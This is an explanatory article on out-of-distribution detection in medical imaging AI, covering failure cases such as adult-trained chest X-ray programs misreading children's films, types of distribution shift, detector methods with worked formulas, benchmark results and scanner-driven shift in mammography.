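# Out-of-distribution detection in deployed medical imaging systems

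## What does it mean for a medical image to be out of distribution?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection in medical imaging is the attempt to automatically identify images that differ in kind from those used to train an AI system. Hospitals use such systems to look for disease in X-rays, scans, skin photographs and microscope slides, and to outline organs and tumours. Developers train and test each system on images from particular machines, patients and diseases. Its accuracy can drop on other images without any error message. An OOD detector is a second procedure that runs alongside the system, scores each image for unfamiliarity and flags it when the score passes a threshold.

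Shin, Son and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults*, ran a four-month-old girl's normal chest X-ray from a South Korean hospital through Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial program intended for patients aged 19 or over. The program marked her thymus, a gland behind the breastbone that is large in babies and small in adults, as a nodule and as consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material, as in pneumonia). It gave an abnormality score of 88%, where anything above 15% counts as a finding. A 17-month-old boy in the same study, who did have pneumonia, scored 91%, so a doctor could not have told the mistake from the correct finding from the scores alone.

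Shin and colleagues tested a program intended for adults on 2,273 chest X-rays of patients aged 18 or under, and it was right 87.5% of the time. They then excluded its readings of enlarged hearts, which doctors judge by different proportions in babies. Children aged two or under accounted for 81.5% of the remaining errors, and accuracy for older children was 96.9%, close to the 97–99% that the vendor reports for adults. These accuracy figures may be slightly too high, because the radiologist who set the reference answers could consult the program's output.

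### Why a model always returns something

An image classifier is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train it, developers feed it labelled images, measure how far its outputs are from the labels, and adjust the weights in small steps to reduce the difference. In *A knee cannot have lung disease*, Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2022) trained a version of CheXnet, a widely used research classifier, this way on 78,468 chest X-rays. It has 15 outputs, one for each of 14 diseases or abnormalities and one for "no finding". For each output, the network computes a raw score x, and the function 1/(1 + e^−x) converts it to a number between 0 and 1, which users read as a probability.

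A segmentation model, which outlines an organ or a tumour, does much the same thing pixel by pixel. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024) describes segmentation as classifying each pixel, or each voxel in a three-dimensional scan. The pixels that share a label form a mask, which gives the outline.

Neither kind of model has an output for "wrong sort of image". Both can process any grid of numbers of the right size, including an X-ray of a knee instead of a chest. When Wollek and colleagues ran CheXnet on X-rays of other body parts with no detector attached, it rejected none of them. They attribute this to a "closed world" assumption that every input is a chest X-ray. In the original 14-output design, zero on every output means a healthy chest, so even the best available response to a knee X-ray would have been to report a healthy chest.

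The scores often do not fall when the input is strange. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024) points to a known weakness of networks built from rectified linear units, which pass positive values on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network is made of straight-line pieces. Far from the training data, its raw scores can keep rising along the last piece, and the score squeezed into the range 0 to 1 then approaches 1.

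### What can change

A distribution here is the pattern of which images and labels occur together and how often. An image is therefore out of distribution (OOD) only relative to a particular training set. For example, a baby's chest X-ray is OOD for a model trained on adults but not for one trained on babies.

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) treats an image as an imperfect measurement of the patient's anatomy, and sorts the changes by whether they affect the measurement or the anatomy. Acquisition shift is a change in the measurement, such as a new scanner, protocol, stain or software version. In pathology, for example, *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) uses a collection of tumour slides in which some groups differ from the training group mainly in the device used to digitise the slides.

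Population shift is a change in the patients being imaged, such as in their age, skin tone or rate of disease. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) gives a dermatology example in which the training photographs came from clinics in the United States and the test photographs from Australia and New Zealand. The cameras also changed, from consumer models to those used by a teledermatology service. Population and equipment often change together like this. Castro and colleagues imagine a brain MRI model trained on scans of older patients from a powerful research scanner, then used on younger clinical patients in ordinary scanners. If its accuracy fell, it would not be immediately clear which change was responsible.

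A change in how common a disease is, which Castro and colleagues call prevalence shift, should be considered separately from a change in how the images look. If pneumonia cases double over a winter, each pneumonia film still looks like the ones in the training set, but pneumonia films make up a larger share of the images.

An unseen condition is a disease or finding absent from the model's training classes. Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, ran a later version of the Lunit program on a chest x-ray of a ten-year-old with a history of Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, in the first right rib. Bone tumour is not one of the ten findings the program can report. It highlighted the correct area, with a score of 73%, but labelled it consolidation, fibrosis and nodule.

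An image can also be out of distribution simply because it was sent to the wrong model. If a patient has several body parts X-rayed and someone mixes up the labels, the knee X-ray may go to the lung model. Wollek and colleagues worry less about the absurd diagnosis than about its effect on the queue. If software moves urgent-looking X-rays to the front, a knee X-ray with a high score can delay a patient with a collapsed lung.

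Researchers also grade OOD images by how much they differ from the training data. Far-OOD images differ grossly, such as a knee image given to a model trained on chest films, while near-OOD images differ subtly, such as a chest film showing a disease absent from training. Papers draw the line between the two differently. Gutbrod and colleagues trained one of their classifiers on a single type of brain MRI and classed CT scans of the same people's heads as near-OOD. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (Abdi, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) defines far-OOD as a change of image type, which would make those CT scans far-OOD. Gutbrod and colleagues don't count images from a new scanner as OOD if the diagnoses are the same as before. They call these images "covariate-shifted in-distribution", but argue that detectors should still be able to pick them out.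 The classification of children's chest films has also varied. *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) groups them with blurred and badly positioned images, as inputs "incorrectly prepared". Anyone comparing two benchmarks has to check how each one classified its images.

### Four checks that are easy to confuse

When OOD detection flags an image, the clinician learns that it is unlike the training images, but not whether the model's output is wrong. In *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024) give the example of a new hospital, where every scan is technically OOD but only some of the segmentations fail. They add that segmentation can fail on familiar scans too. Similarly, a classifier may get a mole wrong because it is hard to tell whether it is benign or malignant,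 even if the training images included many like it.

Failure detection predicts whether a model's output on an image is wrong, regardless of whether the image is familiar. Zenk and colleagues formalise it as a confidence score that may depend on the image, the output and the model, with a threshold below which the user rejects the output. A common way to get such a score is to measure disagreement between several copies of a model trained on different portions of the data. *IMPACT-Seg* (2026) tested two segmentation networks on outside CT and MRI scans, and reviewing the 20% most uncertain structures caught 75% of failures for one network and 81% for the other. But when a network left out a structure entirely, there was no outline whose uncertainty could be measured. Failures of this kind went undetected 75 times for one network and 88 for the other, so clinicians still need to check for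 missing structures when there is no warning.

OOD detection and failure detection overlap in practice. *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (2026) deals with commercial models that show the user only the finished mask. It measures each case's distance from a set of reference cases, a typical OOD technique, and uses that distance to predict failure. Whether this works depends on how closely a case's distance is related to the model's error, which has to be measured for each model.

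Drift monitoring checks a stream of images or outputs for changes in their distribution over time. It is the natural tool for detecting prevalence shift. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues simulated a rise in pneumonia from 4% to 20% of chest films and looked for it by comparing groups of model outputs. This kind of monitoring can detect that something has changed since last month, but it needs a batch of images to do so and cannot identify which patient's result to distrust.

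Image quality control checks whether an image is technically fit to read. Agarwal and colleagues began with 1,000 children's films and discarded 42 for faults such as strong rotation, motion or a chest partly out of the frame. The film of the child with Ewing sarcoma correctly passed because it had no technical faults. So a good quality score is no evidence that the model can handle the image. Quality control and out-of-distribution detection still overlap, since Hong and colleagues count blur and poor contrast among the changes that can push an image out of distribution.

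Researchers also disagree about whether OOD detection includes anomaly detection, which in medical imaging usually means training on healthy images and flagging disease. Hong and colleagues exclude it because finding disease is then the main task, and there is no second model to protect. Abdi and colleagues call it OOD detection, and in some of their tests "in distribution" means healthy. A good result on those tests is little evidence that a method can guard a diagnostic model, for which sick patients are the normal input.

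### Validated scope

Cao and colleagues write that a safe system "should withhold diagnosis on cases outside its validated expertise", and they equate that expertise with the training distribution. This is convenient for a benchmark, but a real device's validated expertise is not the same as its training distribution.

A device's validated scope is the patients, equipment, image types and conditions for which someone has shown how it performs. In machine learning, however, a "validation set" is a set of images that researchers use to monitor training during development, and they measure performance afterwards on a separate test set, as Castro and colleagues explain. A device can be validated on images it never trained on. The developers of the Lunit program trained it on 262,445 films of adults and tested it on 1,015 others from five independent institutions. Its European certificate covers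 patients from the age of 14, according to Agarwal and colleagues. A 15-year-old is therefore inside the approved use but outside the training data as described.

Conversely, an image can resemble the training data but fall outside the device's approved use. *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging* reports that children make up about 3% of PadChest, a public collection of some 160,000 chest images. A developer who trained on all of it would have used nearly 5,000 images of children, but might still seek approval for adults only. An OOD detector that compares new images with the training set could then accept a child's image, although nobody has shown that the device works on children. Checking the age recorded in the image file would be a simpler way to catch such images, provided the record is right.

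Approval also doesn't prove that a device was validated on the patients it is labelled for. Laborie, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, cite a count of 149 AI devices labelled for use in children in 2024. Only 28 had children in their validation data, 22 had been validated on adults alone, and there was no information for the other 99.

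Performance can be uneven even within the validated scope. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) split the patients at several outside hospitals into those who resembled the development data and those who did not. The usual single accuracy figure was an average of two quite different ones. The error rate was much higher in the dissimilar group, which made up a large share of the patients at three of the hospitals.

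### Counting hits and false alarms

Every one of these checks ends in a score and a cut-off. In symbols, a detector computes s(x) for an image x and flags it when s(x) > τ, where τ is the threshold. The same arithmetic then measures a disease classifier and an OOD detector. Agarwal and colleagues give real counts for the Lunit program on 958 children's films, at the vendor's threshold of 15:

| | Relevant abnormality present | None present | Total |
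|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 175 | 134 | 309 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 624 | 649 |
| Total | 200 | 758 | 958 |

Sensitivity is the percentage of cases that should be flagged that are flagga correctly, here 175 of 200, or 87.5%. Specificity is the percentage of cases that should not be flagged that are correctly left unflagged, here 624 of 758, or 82.3%. Moving the threshold raises one and lowers the other. At 44.5, the threshold that suited these children best, specificity rose to 92.4% and sensitivity fell to 80%, with 15 more missed children and about 76 fewer false alarms.

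AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Here it was 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In tests of OOD detectors, the OOD images are normally the positives, and the AUROC depends heavily on the mix of near and far images. Abdi and colleagues' main detector, working from skin images, reached 0.99 against other types of medical image and 0.77 against skin conditions left out of the reference data.

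Even a detector with a high AUROC can raise mostly false alarms if positives are rare. In the table, one film in five had an abnormality, and 57% of flags were correct. If only one in fifty had an abnormality, fewer than one flag in ten would have been correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. OOD images are likely to be rare in most clinics too. A detector can also miss OOD images. The one that Zamzmi and colleagues built to separate children's chest films from adults' had a sensitivity of 0.854, so about 15 of every 100 children's films would have gone on to the adult model without a flag.

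## How does a detector decide that an image is unfamiliar?

An OOD detector can compute its score s(x) from the diagnostic model's outputs, that model's internal values, or a separate model built for the purpose. Many of these methods are "post-hoc", meaning a developer can add them to a finished model without retraining it. As before, a high score means the image is unfamiliar. Some papers use the opposite convention, so some formulas below have the opposite sign to the published version.

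Developers often set the threshold τ using familiar images alone. For example, *MaRS* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2026) suggests the 95th percentile of the scores of familiar validation images. One familiar image in twenty then raises a false alarm, so a department that runs 200 ordinary scans a day should expect about ten false alarms, however good the detector is.

### Scores from the model's output

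A classifier with K classes ends in K raw scores, known as logits, f₁ to f_K. The softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K))

One of the earliest detectors scores an image's unfamiliarity as one minus the maximum softmax probability, s(x) = 1 − max pᵢ. If the logits are 4, 1 and 0, the top probability is 0.94 and the score is 0.06. If they are 1, 1 and 0, the top probability is 0.42 and the score rises to 0.58.

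Temperature scaling divides every logit by a number T before the softmax. With T = 2, the logits 4, 1 and 0 give a top probability of 0.74 instead of 0.94. Developers fit T on familiar images so that the probabilities better match how often the model is right. This does little for OOD detection, and with two classes it does nothing. The top probability in that case depends only on the gap between the two logits, and dividing every gap by the same T doesn't change how the images rank. In Gutbrod and colleagues' two-class brain MRI test, the AUROC was identical with and without temperature scaling. A related method, ODIN, combines a temperature with a tiny change to the pixels that raises the model's confidence. The confidence tends to rise more for familiar images.

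The energy score also uses the logits:

E(x) = −T · log(exp(f₁/T) + … + exp(f_K/T))

Familiar images should have low energy, so the score is s(x) = E(x). With T = 1, the logits 4, 1 and 0 give an energy of −4.07. The logits 14, 11 and 10 give the same softmax probabilities but an energy of −14.07. The energy score therefore retains the overall size of the logits, which the softmax discards.

All of these scores rely on the model being less confident about strange images, but it often isn't. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, trained classifiers on skin photographs without rulers and on breast ultrasound images without text annotations. They tested the classifiers on 478 images that did contain a ruler or text. They also painted the ruler or text out of a copy of each image, using pixels from elsewhere in that image, and compared the model's outputs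 for the two versions. The ruler or text could raise the model's confidence, for instance by resembling an intensity pattern associated with one diagnosis in the training images. With ResNet18, a common network, the maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.49 for rulers and 0.56 for annotations.

Gutbrod and colleagues tested a model that names the instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery. When it output "grasper", its average probability was 79% on familiar frames but 94% on frames of robotic surgery on pigs, which used different instruments. The features of the robotic instruments were close to those of graspers, so the model may have been using "grasper" for anything that fitted no other class. The energy score had an AUROC of 0.14 on these frames, so it usually rated the robotic frames as the more familiar ones.

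### Distances between internal features

Each layer of a network turns the image into a set of numbers, called features, which the next layer takes as input. Early layers respond to edges and colours, and later ones to patterns that help with the task. A common way to summarise the image is to average each feature map (a grid showing where a pattern occurs) into one number, which gives a list of numbers z.

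The Mahalanobis method then measures how far z lies from the training images. For each class c, the developer computes the mean μ_c of the training features and their covariance matrix Σ_c, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The distance and the score are:

D_c(x) = √((z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (z − μ_c)),  s(x) = the smallest D_c(x) over all classes

Many papers leave out the square root, which doesn't change the order of the images, and many use one covariance matrix for all classes.

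Suppose there are only two features, both with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. They nearly always rise and fall together. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both 2.83 from the mean in ordinary distance. The inverse of the covariance matrix is (1/0.19) times the matrix with rows (1, −0.9) and (−0.9, 1). This gives:

- for (2, 2): √((4 + 4 − 7.2)/0.19) = √4.21 ≈ 2.05
- for (2, −2): √((4 + 4 + 7.2)/0.19) = √80 ≈ 8.94

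The method divides each distance by the usual spread in that direction. The spread is √1.9 ≈ 1.38 along the diagonal where the features agree, and √0.1 ≈ 0.32 along the diagonal where they disagree. An image whose features are each normal can therefore still have a high score if their combination is rare.

The covariance matrix is hard to estimate from few images. In one test, Di Salvo and colleagues had 1,535 training images of skin lesions and 384 features per image, so the matrix contained 73,920 separate variances and covariances. They also found that a recent Mahalanobis method generally performed worse when they moved to networks with 768 features.

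The nearest-neighbour method stores the features of all the training images, and s(x) is the distance from z to the k-th closest of them. It needs no covariance matrix or class labels and makes no assumption about the shape of the training data. The Residual method scores an image by how far its features depart from the mean in only those directions where the training features hardly vary. ViM combines the Residual score with the energy score.

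Developers also have to choose the layer at which to measure the distance. In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (2023), Anthony and Kamnitsas measured it after every operation in a network. They first added grey squares or white rings to chest X-rays, and the two shapes were easiest to detect at different depths. They then labelled half the frontal X-rays in CheXpert, a large public collection, by hand to find pacemakers and other devices, and trained a classifier on X-rays without devices. The AUROC for detecting pacemakers was only 0.57 at the last hidden layer, where researchers most often apply the method, and 0.75 at the best point in the network. When they trained on men's X-rays and tested on women's, the figures were 0.56 and 0.72, and the best point was at a different place in the network.

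A developer can't know in advance which layer will work best, because that depends on which unfamiliar images turn up. Anthony and Kamnitsas suggest running four detectors at different depths and flagging an image if any of them does. This reached a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 71.4% on pacemakers and women's X-rays together, compared with 68.1% for the best weighted sum of layers. They present the result as an upper bound because they tuned the thresholds on these same two tasks.

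Feature methods also fail when the features leave out whatever is unusual about the image. Training a network to name surgical instruments does little to make it encode smoke from burnt tissue, especially in parts of the frame without an instrument. On frames with a moderate amount of smoke, Gutbrod and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.38 for the Mahalanobis method and 0.24 for nearest neighbours. They expect smoke would affect the features more if the task were identifying organs, because it would hide parts of the organs.

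### Comparing an image with training data that cannot leave its site

The nearest-neighbour method needs the training images, or their features, at the hospital that uses the model. Privacy rules, commercial secrecy and the size of the data often rule this out. *DIsoN* (Wagner, Saha and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison without moving any images. For each new image, the hospital and the developer together train a small classifier to tell that image apart from the training set. If the two are easy to separate, the image is probably unfamiliar.

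The classifier starts from the weights of the diagnostic model. In each round, the developer trains a copy on the original training images, labelled 0, while the hospital trains another copy on the new image, labelled 1. The hospital sends back its updated weights, and the developer averages the two copies, with its own counting for 0.8 of the average. Training stops when the classifier has labelled the new image correctly five times in a row and at least 85% of the training images correctly. The fewer rounds it takes, the more unfamiliar the image. Random crops and flips make it harder for the network to memorise the new image, because memorising would make every image look easy to separate. In the main version, the developer uses only training images from the class that the diagnostic model predicted for the new image.

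Wagner and colleagues tested DIsoN on 12 tasks. Its AUROC was 0.84 for pacemakers, 0.88 for rulers and 0.67 for ultrasound annotations, an average of 0.79. The best competing method averaged 0.74 and required special training of the diagnostic model. The Mahalanobis method averaged 0.63, but a better choice of layer would probably have narrowed the gap, because its AUROC of 0.56 for pacemakers was close to what Anthony and Kamnitsas got at the last hidden layer. On the nine pathology tasks, DIsoN averaged 0.69 for subtle differences and 0.98 for gross ones.

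Checking each image takes between 40 seconds and 4 minutes. That might be acceptable for a scan that a radiologist will read in an hour, but not for live surgical video. The hospital also needs a working connection to the developer for every image it checks.

### Disagreement between copies of a model

A developer can train several copies of the same model from different random starting points and check whether they agree. If copy m outputs probabilities p_m, and p̄ is the average over the copies, a standard measure of disagreement is:

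s(x) = H(p̄) − average of H(p_m),  where H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

H is the entropy, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. If two copies both give pneumonia a probability of 0.5, the average is 0.5 and the disagreement is zero. If one gives 0.95 and the other 0.05, the average is still 0.5, but the disagreement is 0.49. Monte Carlo dropout, which takes less computation, runs one model many times while randomly switching off parts of it. For segmentation, the equivalent is to compare the outlines the copies produce, for example with a score called Pairwise Surface DSC.

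The gains have been small in tests on added objects. In the 2023 pacemaker experiment, averaging the probabilities of three networks raised the AUROC from 0.584 to 0.597. To detect rulers, Anthony and Kamnitsas ran the network 100 times per image with dropout and measured the disagreement between runs, which gave an AUROC of 0.495, against 0.493 for a single run. A likely reason is that the copies learn the same associations from the same images, so a ruler that misleads one also misleads the others.

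### Models of what familiar images look like

Some detectors are models trained on familiar images, separately from the diagnostic model. They need no diagnostic labels and work even if the vendor reveals nothing about its product.

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from that code. If x is the original image and x̂ is the rebuilt one, the score is the reconstruction error, s(x) = ‖x − x̂‖². A network trained only on familiar images should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, giving them high scores. However, it sometimes rebuilds an unfamiliar image well, and the detector misses it.

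Di Salvo and colleagues argue that the error measure is also at fault. They had the autoencoder rebuild features from a general-purpose vision network instead of pixels, and replaced the plain squared error with a Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to errors in features that the autoencoder normally rebuilds accurately. On tumour images that differed subtly from the training set, this raised the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.83. For types of skin lesion missing from training, it rose only from 0.51 to 0.59, and none of the nine methods they compared did better.

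Other generative models estimate how probable an image is, so a natural score for unfamiliarity is s(x) = −log p(x). This score can perform worse than guessing. Abdi and colleagues tested one such model, GLOW, on medical images of a completely different type from its training set. Its average AUROC was 0.35, meaning that it usually assigned higher probability to the foreign images than to the familiar ones.

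For example, if images have 10,000 independent pixel values, each with mean 0 and variance 1, the most probable image is zero everywhere. But almost every image drawn from this distribution lies about 100 units away from it (the square root of 10,000), and a blank image practically never occurs. A detector that uses only probability would accept the blank image. A better test is whether an image is typical, meaning that its probability is similar to that of ordinary samples. When Abdi and colleagues used a typicality score with the same kind of model, the average AUROC on foreign image types rose to 0.86.

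Their own method uses a diffusion model, which is a network trained to estimate the noise in a noisy image. Earlier detectors added noise to an image, removed it again in many small steps, and compared the result with the original. Abdi and colleagues skip the removal. They add noise in five steps and record the network's noise estimate ε_t at each one. The score is:

s(x) = ‖Σ ε_t‖ᵖ + ‖Σ ∂ε_t/∂t‖ᵖ,  with p = 3

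The left-hand term adds up the estimates. The right-hand term adds up how quickly they change, which reflects how sharply the path from image to noise bends. The detector then fits a smooth curve to the distribution of scores from familiar validation images and flags any image whose score is rare under that curve.

This takes 55 milliseconds per image on a high-end graphics processor, compared with 940 for the reconstruction method it was tested against. A single model trained on pathology images (or on microscope images of kidney tissue, for greyscale tasks) had an average AUROC of 0.83 on classes left out of the reference data and 0.94 on other image types. The reconstruction method averaged 0.76 and 0.77, respectively. Performance depends heavily on the training data, though. On a blood-cell test, the AUROC was 0.90 after training on pathology images and 0.60 after training on everyday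 photographs. The method also can't show which part of an image is unusual.

### Training with example outliers

Developers can also show the model examples of what it should flag. In outlier exposure, they add a term to the training loss:

loss = classification loss + λ · (average over outliers of −(1/K) Σ log pᵢ)

The added term is smallest when the model gives all K classes the same probability, so training pushes the model towards equal probabilities on the outliers. The weight λ sets how strongly the term influences training. Another option is to leave the model unchanged and train a simple classifier on its features to separate familiar images from outliers.

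The outliers can be real or synthetic, and synthetic ones haven't always helped. In Abdi and colleagues' comparison, two classifiers trained with synthetic outliers averaged 0.53 and 0.60 on left-out classes. A third, trained without outliers, averaged 0.57 and beat both on other image types. But an energy-based model that used synthetic outliers reached 0.80 on left-out classes and 0.98 on other image types, so the results depend heavily on how the outliers are made and used.

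The main risk of using example outliers is that the detector learns to recognise those outliers and little else. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) demonstrated this with a Mahalanobis method that adds up the distances from several layers, using example outliers to decide how much weight each layer gets. Early layers got more weight for some tumour slides, middle layers for surgical video and late layers for photographs. Even two sets of outlier photographs of similar difficulty led to different weights.

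The families make quite different demands on the hospital and the developer:

| Method | Data and labels | Access to the diagnostic model | Extra computation per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | None | Output probabilities | Almost none |
| Temperature scaling | Labelled familiar images | Logits | Almost none |
| Energy score | None | Logits | Almost none |
| Mahalanobis distance | Training images with class labels | Internal features | One small matrix calculation |
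| Nearest neighbours | Stored features of the training images | Internal features | A search through the stored features |
| DIsoN | Training images, which stay with the developer | Weights, and a live link to the developer | 40 seconds to 4 minutes |
| Ensemble | Labelled training images | Several trained copies | One run per copy |
| Reconstruction | Familiar images | None | One or more runs of a second model |
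| Diffusion trajectory | Familiar images | None | Five runs of a second model |
| Outlier exposure | Labelled training images and example outliers | Retraining | Almost none |

### Which family does best?

The Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis (MOOD) challenge, which began in 2020, was an early attempt to compare methods on equal terms. According to Gutbrod and colleagues, it supplied brain MRI scans of healthy adults and CT scans of patients over 50 who had been referred for colonoscopy. The test scans contained artificial corruptions and unseen medical conditions. Results varied widely by type of anomaly, and no method was robust enough for immediate clinical use. *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) found that output-based methods were also inconsistent, with some doing well on one task and badly on another.

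OpenMIBOOD, which Gutbrod and colleagues published in 2025, is broader. It compares 24 post-hoc methods on 14 datasets, built around three classifiers. One sorts small crops from tumour slides into dividing cells, lookalikes and neither. Another names instruments in gallbladder surgery, and the third separates normal brain MRI scans from those of people with Alzheimer's disease. Each has its own near-OOD and far-OOD images, and also images that differ mainly in a factor such as the scanner or the amount of smoke. The researchers ranked the methods on the near-OOD images, where they thought a miss would be most dangerous. They also ran all 24 on ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs. The table gives the near-OOD AUROC for some of them:

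| Method | Tumour cells | Surgical video | Brain MRI | Medical average | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, weighted over layers | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| ViM | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Mahalanobis, one late layer | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| SCALE | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
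| Energy score | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.76 |

Methods that use internal features did best on the medical images, and the methods ranked differently than they had on photographs. SCALE, which rescales the last layer's features before computing an energy score, was the best of the 24 methods on photographs but averaged only 0.60 on medical images. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less than photographs and that medical models have fewer classes, so familiar images may form tighter clusters, but they leave this for further research.

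The top score of 0.96 probably overstates performance, because the method that achieved it, the same layer-weighted one that Krumpl and colleagues examined, set its weights using outliers from the same collections that supplied the test images. The method also seems to respond mostly to equipment. Its AUROC was about 0.99 for five groups of tumour slides that differed from the training slides in scanner or staining as well as tumour type, but only 0.72 and 0.74 for the two groups made with the same scanner and staining. This fits Hong and colleagues' observation that Mahalanobis methods tend to do poorly when the change is in the meaning of the image, such as a new disease.

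The surgical figures also need caution because all 427 familiar test frames came from a single operation. If that operation looked unusual, every detector would have been less accurate at telling its frames from foreign ones.

Krumpl and colleagues repeated the medical tests in 2026 and also found that feature methods beat output methods. They added a detector, PRISM, that doesn't require choosing a layer. It joins features from across the network into one long list and finds the 512 directions in which the training images vary most. The score is the Mahalanobis distance within those directions, multiplied by the squared length of the part outside them. PRISM needs no outliers and averaged 0.95 on the medical tests, over near and far images together, compared with 0.85 for the best older method that also works without outliers.

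Feature methods fairly clearly have the advantage on medical images, but it is less clear that output methods have the advantage on photographs. Krumpl and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.90 on ImageNet for the one-layer Mahalanobis method and 0.42 for the energy score, which reverses Gutbrod and colleagues' ranking. They tested on more extreme outliers, which may explain part of the difference. *MahaVar* (2026) reports 0.67 for the Mahalanobis method, almost exactly what Gutbrod and colleagues' figures give for the same five test sets. However, on *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a new and harder photograph benchmark, some form of Mahalanobis score was the best or within 2.3 percentage points of the best for every network.

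The ranking also depends on what the detector is for. In Anthony and Kamnitsas' 2024 ultrasound test with ResNet18, the Mahalanobis score was much better than the maximum softmax probability at finding annotated images, with an AUROC of 0.77 against 0.56. It was worse at finding images that the model had misdiagnosed, at 0.53 against 0.66. Anthony and Kamnitsas therefore recommend using both, first removing images with unfamiliar features and then those with low confidence. In their tests, this made the remaining diagnoses the most trustworthy, but it also left more patients without an automated result.

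## Do detectors notice a new scanner or imaging protocol in radiology?

In radiology, a software update can be enough to cause acquisition shift. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output*, collected settings, mostly from 2023, for 498 breast X-ray machines across the United Kingdom. The machines included seven models, and each model ran between two and seven versions of its workstation software. An AI program sold nationwide would have to work with all of them.

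### What changes in the image

An X-ray detector counts the photons that reach each point. If a point receives N photons on average, the count varies randomly by about √N, so the noise relative to the signal is 1/√N. Raising the dose by 50% therefore cuts the relative noise by about 18%. In the British audit, Siemens machines ran at between 80% and 150% of the manufacturer's standard dose.

Mammography software turns the raw X-ray data into a picture for the radiologist by reducing noise, sharpening edges and adjusting contrast. Manufacturers do this differently. Of the four whose mammograms appear in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (2023), Hologic emphasises sharp features the most and Siemens the least. AI companies mostly train their models on these processed pictures because hospitals rarely keep the raw data for long. A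 processing update can therefore change what the AI receives even if the X-ray hardware stays the same. Mackenzie and colleagues list Hologic updates that altered the dose for small breasts, the brightness of implants and the look of the skin line.

A CT scanner measures X-rays passing through the body from many angles, and a computer reconstructs slices from the measurements using a filter called the reconstruction kernel. A sharp kernel preserves fine detail but amplifies noise, while a smooth kernel suppresses both. The same measurements can therefore produce quite different images.

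Slice thickness affects how bright a small nodule looks on CT, because each slice averages the tissue through its depth. CT brightness is measured on a fixed scale, in Hounsfield units, where air is −1,000 and water is 0. Suppose a nodule 2 mm thick measures 50 and the lung around it measures −850. A 2 mm slice that exactly contains the nodule shows it at 50. A 5 mm slice averages it with 3 mm of lung and shows it much fainter, at (2 × 50 − 3 × 850)/5 = −490.

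The timing of contrast also changes how a CT scan looks. Radiographers often inject this iodine dye, which brightens the arteries first and the veins and organs later. A tumour that stands out from the liver in an early scan can blend into it less than a minute later.

MRI has no fixed brightness scale. How bright a given tissue appears depends on the strength of the magnet, the timing of the radio pulses and the equipment that receives the signal. Rescaling a whole scan can correct its overall brightness, but not a change in how bright one tissue is relative to the others.

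Radiologists may not notice some scanner or protocol changes, because they look for shapes and patterns, can adjust the brightness on screen, and view images that manufacturers process to suit human eyes. A neural network calculates directly with the pixel values, so a slight change in noise or sharpness across the whole image can change its score. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) compared radiologists and AI on 28,278 mammograms. Each standard deviation of extra X-ray exposure lowered the specificity of a combined AI model by 4.5 percentage points, with no significant effect on radiologists. Pressing the breast harder lowered radiologists' specificity by 1.3 points, with no significant effect on the AI.

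### Harm in breast screening

Researchers in Grampian, north-east Scotland, ran a commercial program called Mia on mammograms from 55,916 past screening visits. All the images came from five machines of one Hologic model, the Selenia Dimensions. The vendor had calibrated Mia on an older Hologic model, among others, but had not evaluated it on this one. At the vendor's preset threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women for further tests, compared with the 5.0% the screening service actually recalled.

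Mia's AUROC was still 0.95. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so if every score rises, women with cancer still rank above women without it, but many more women cross a fixed threshold. A good AUROC at a new hospital therefore doesn't guarantee that the program will be usable there with its existing threshold.

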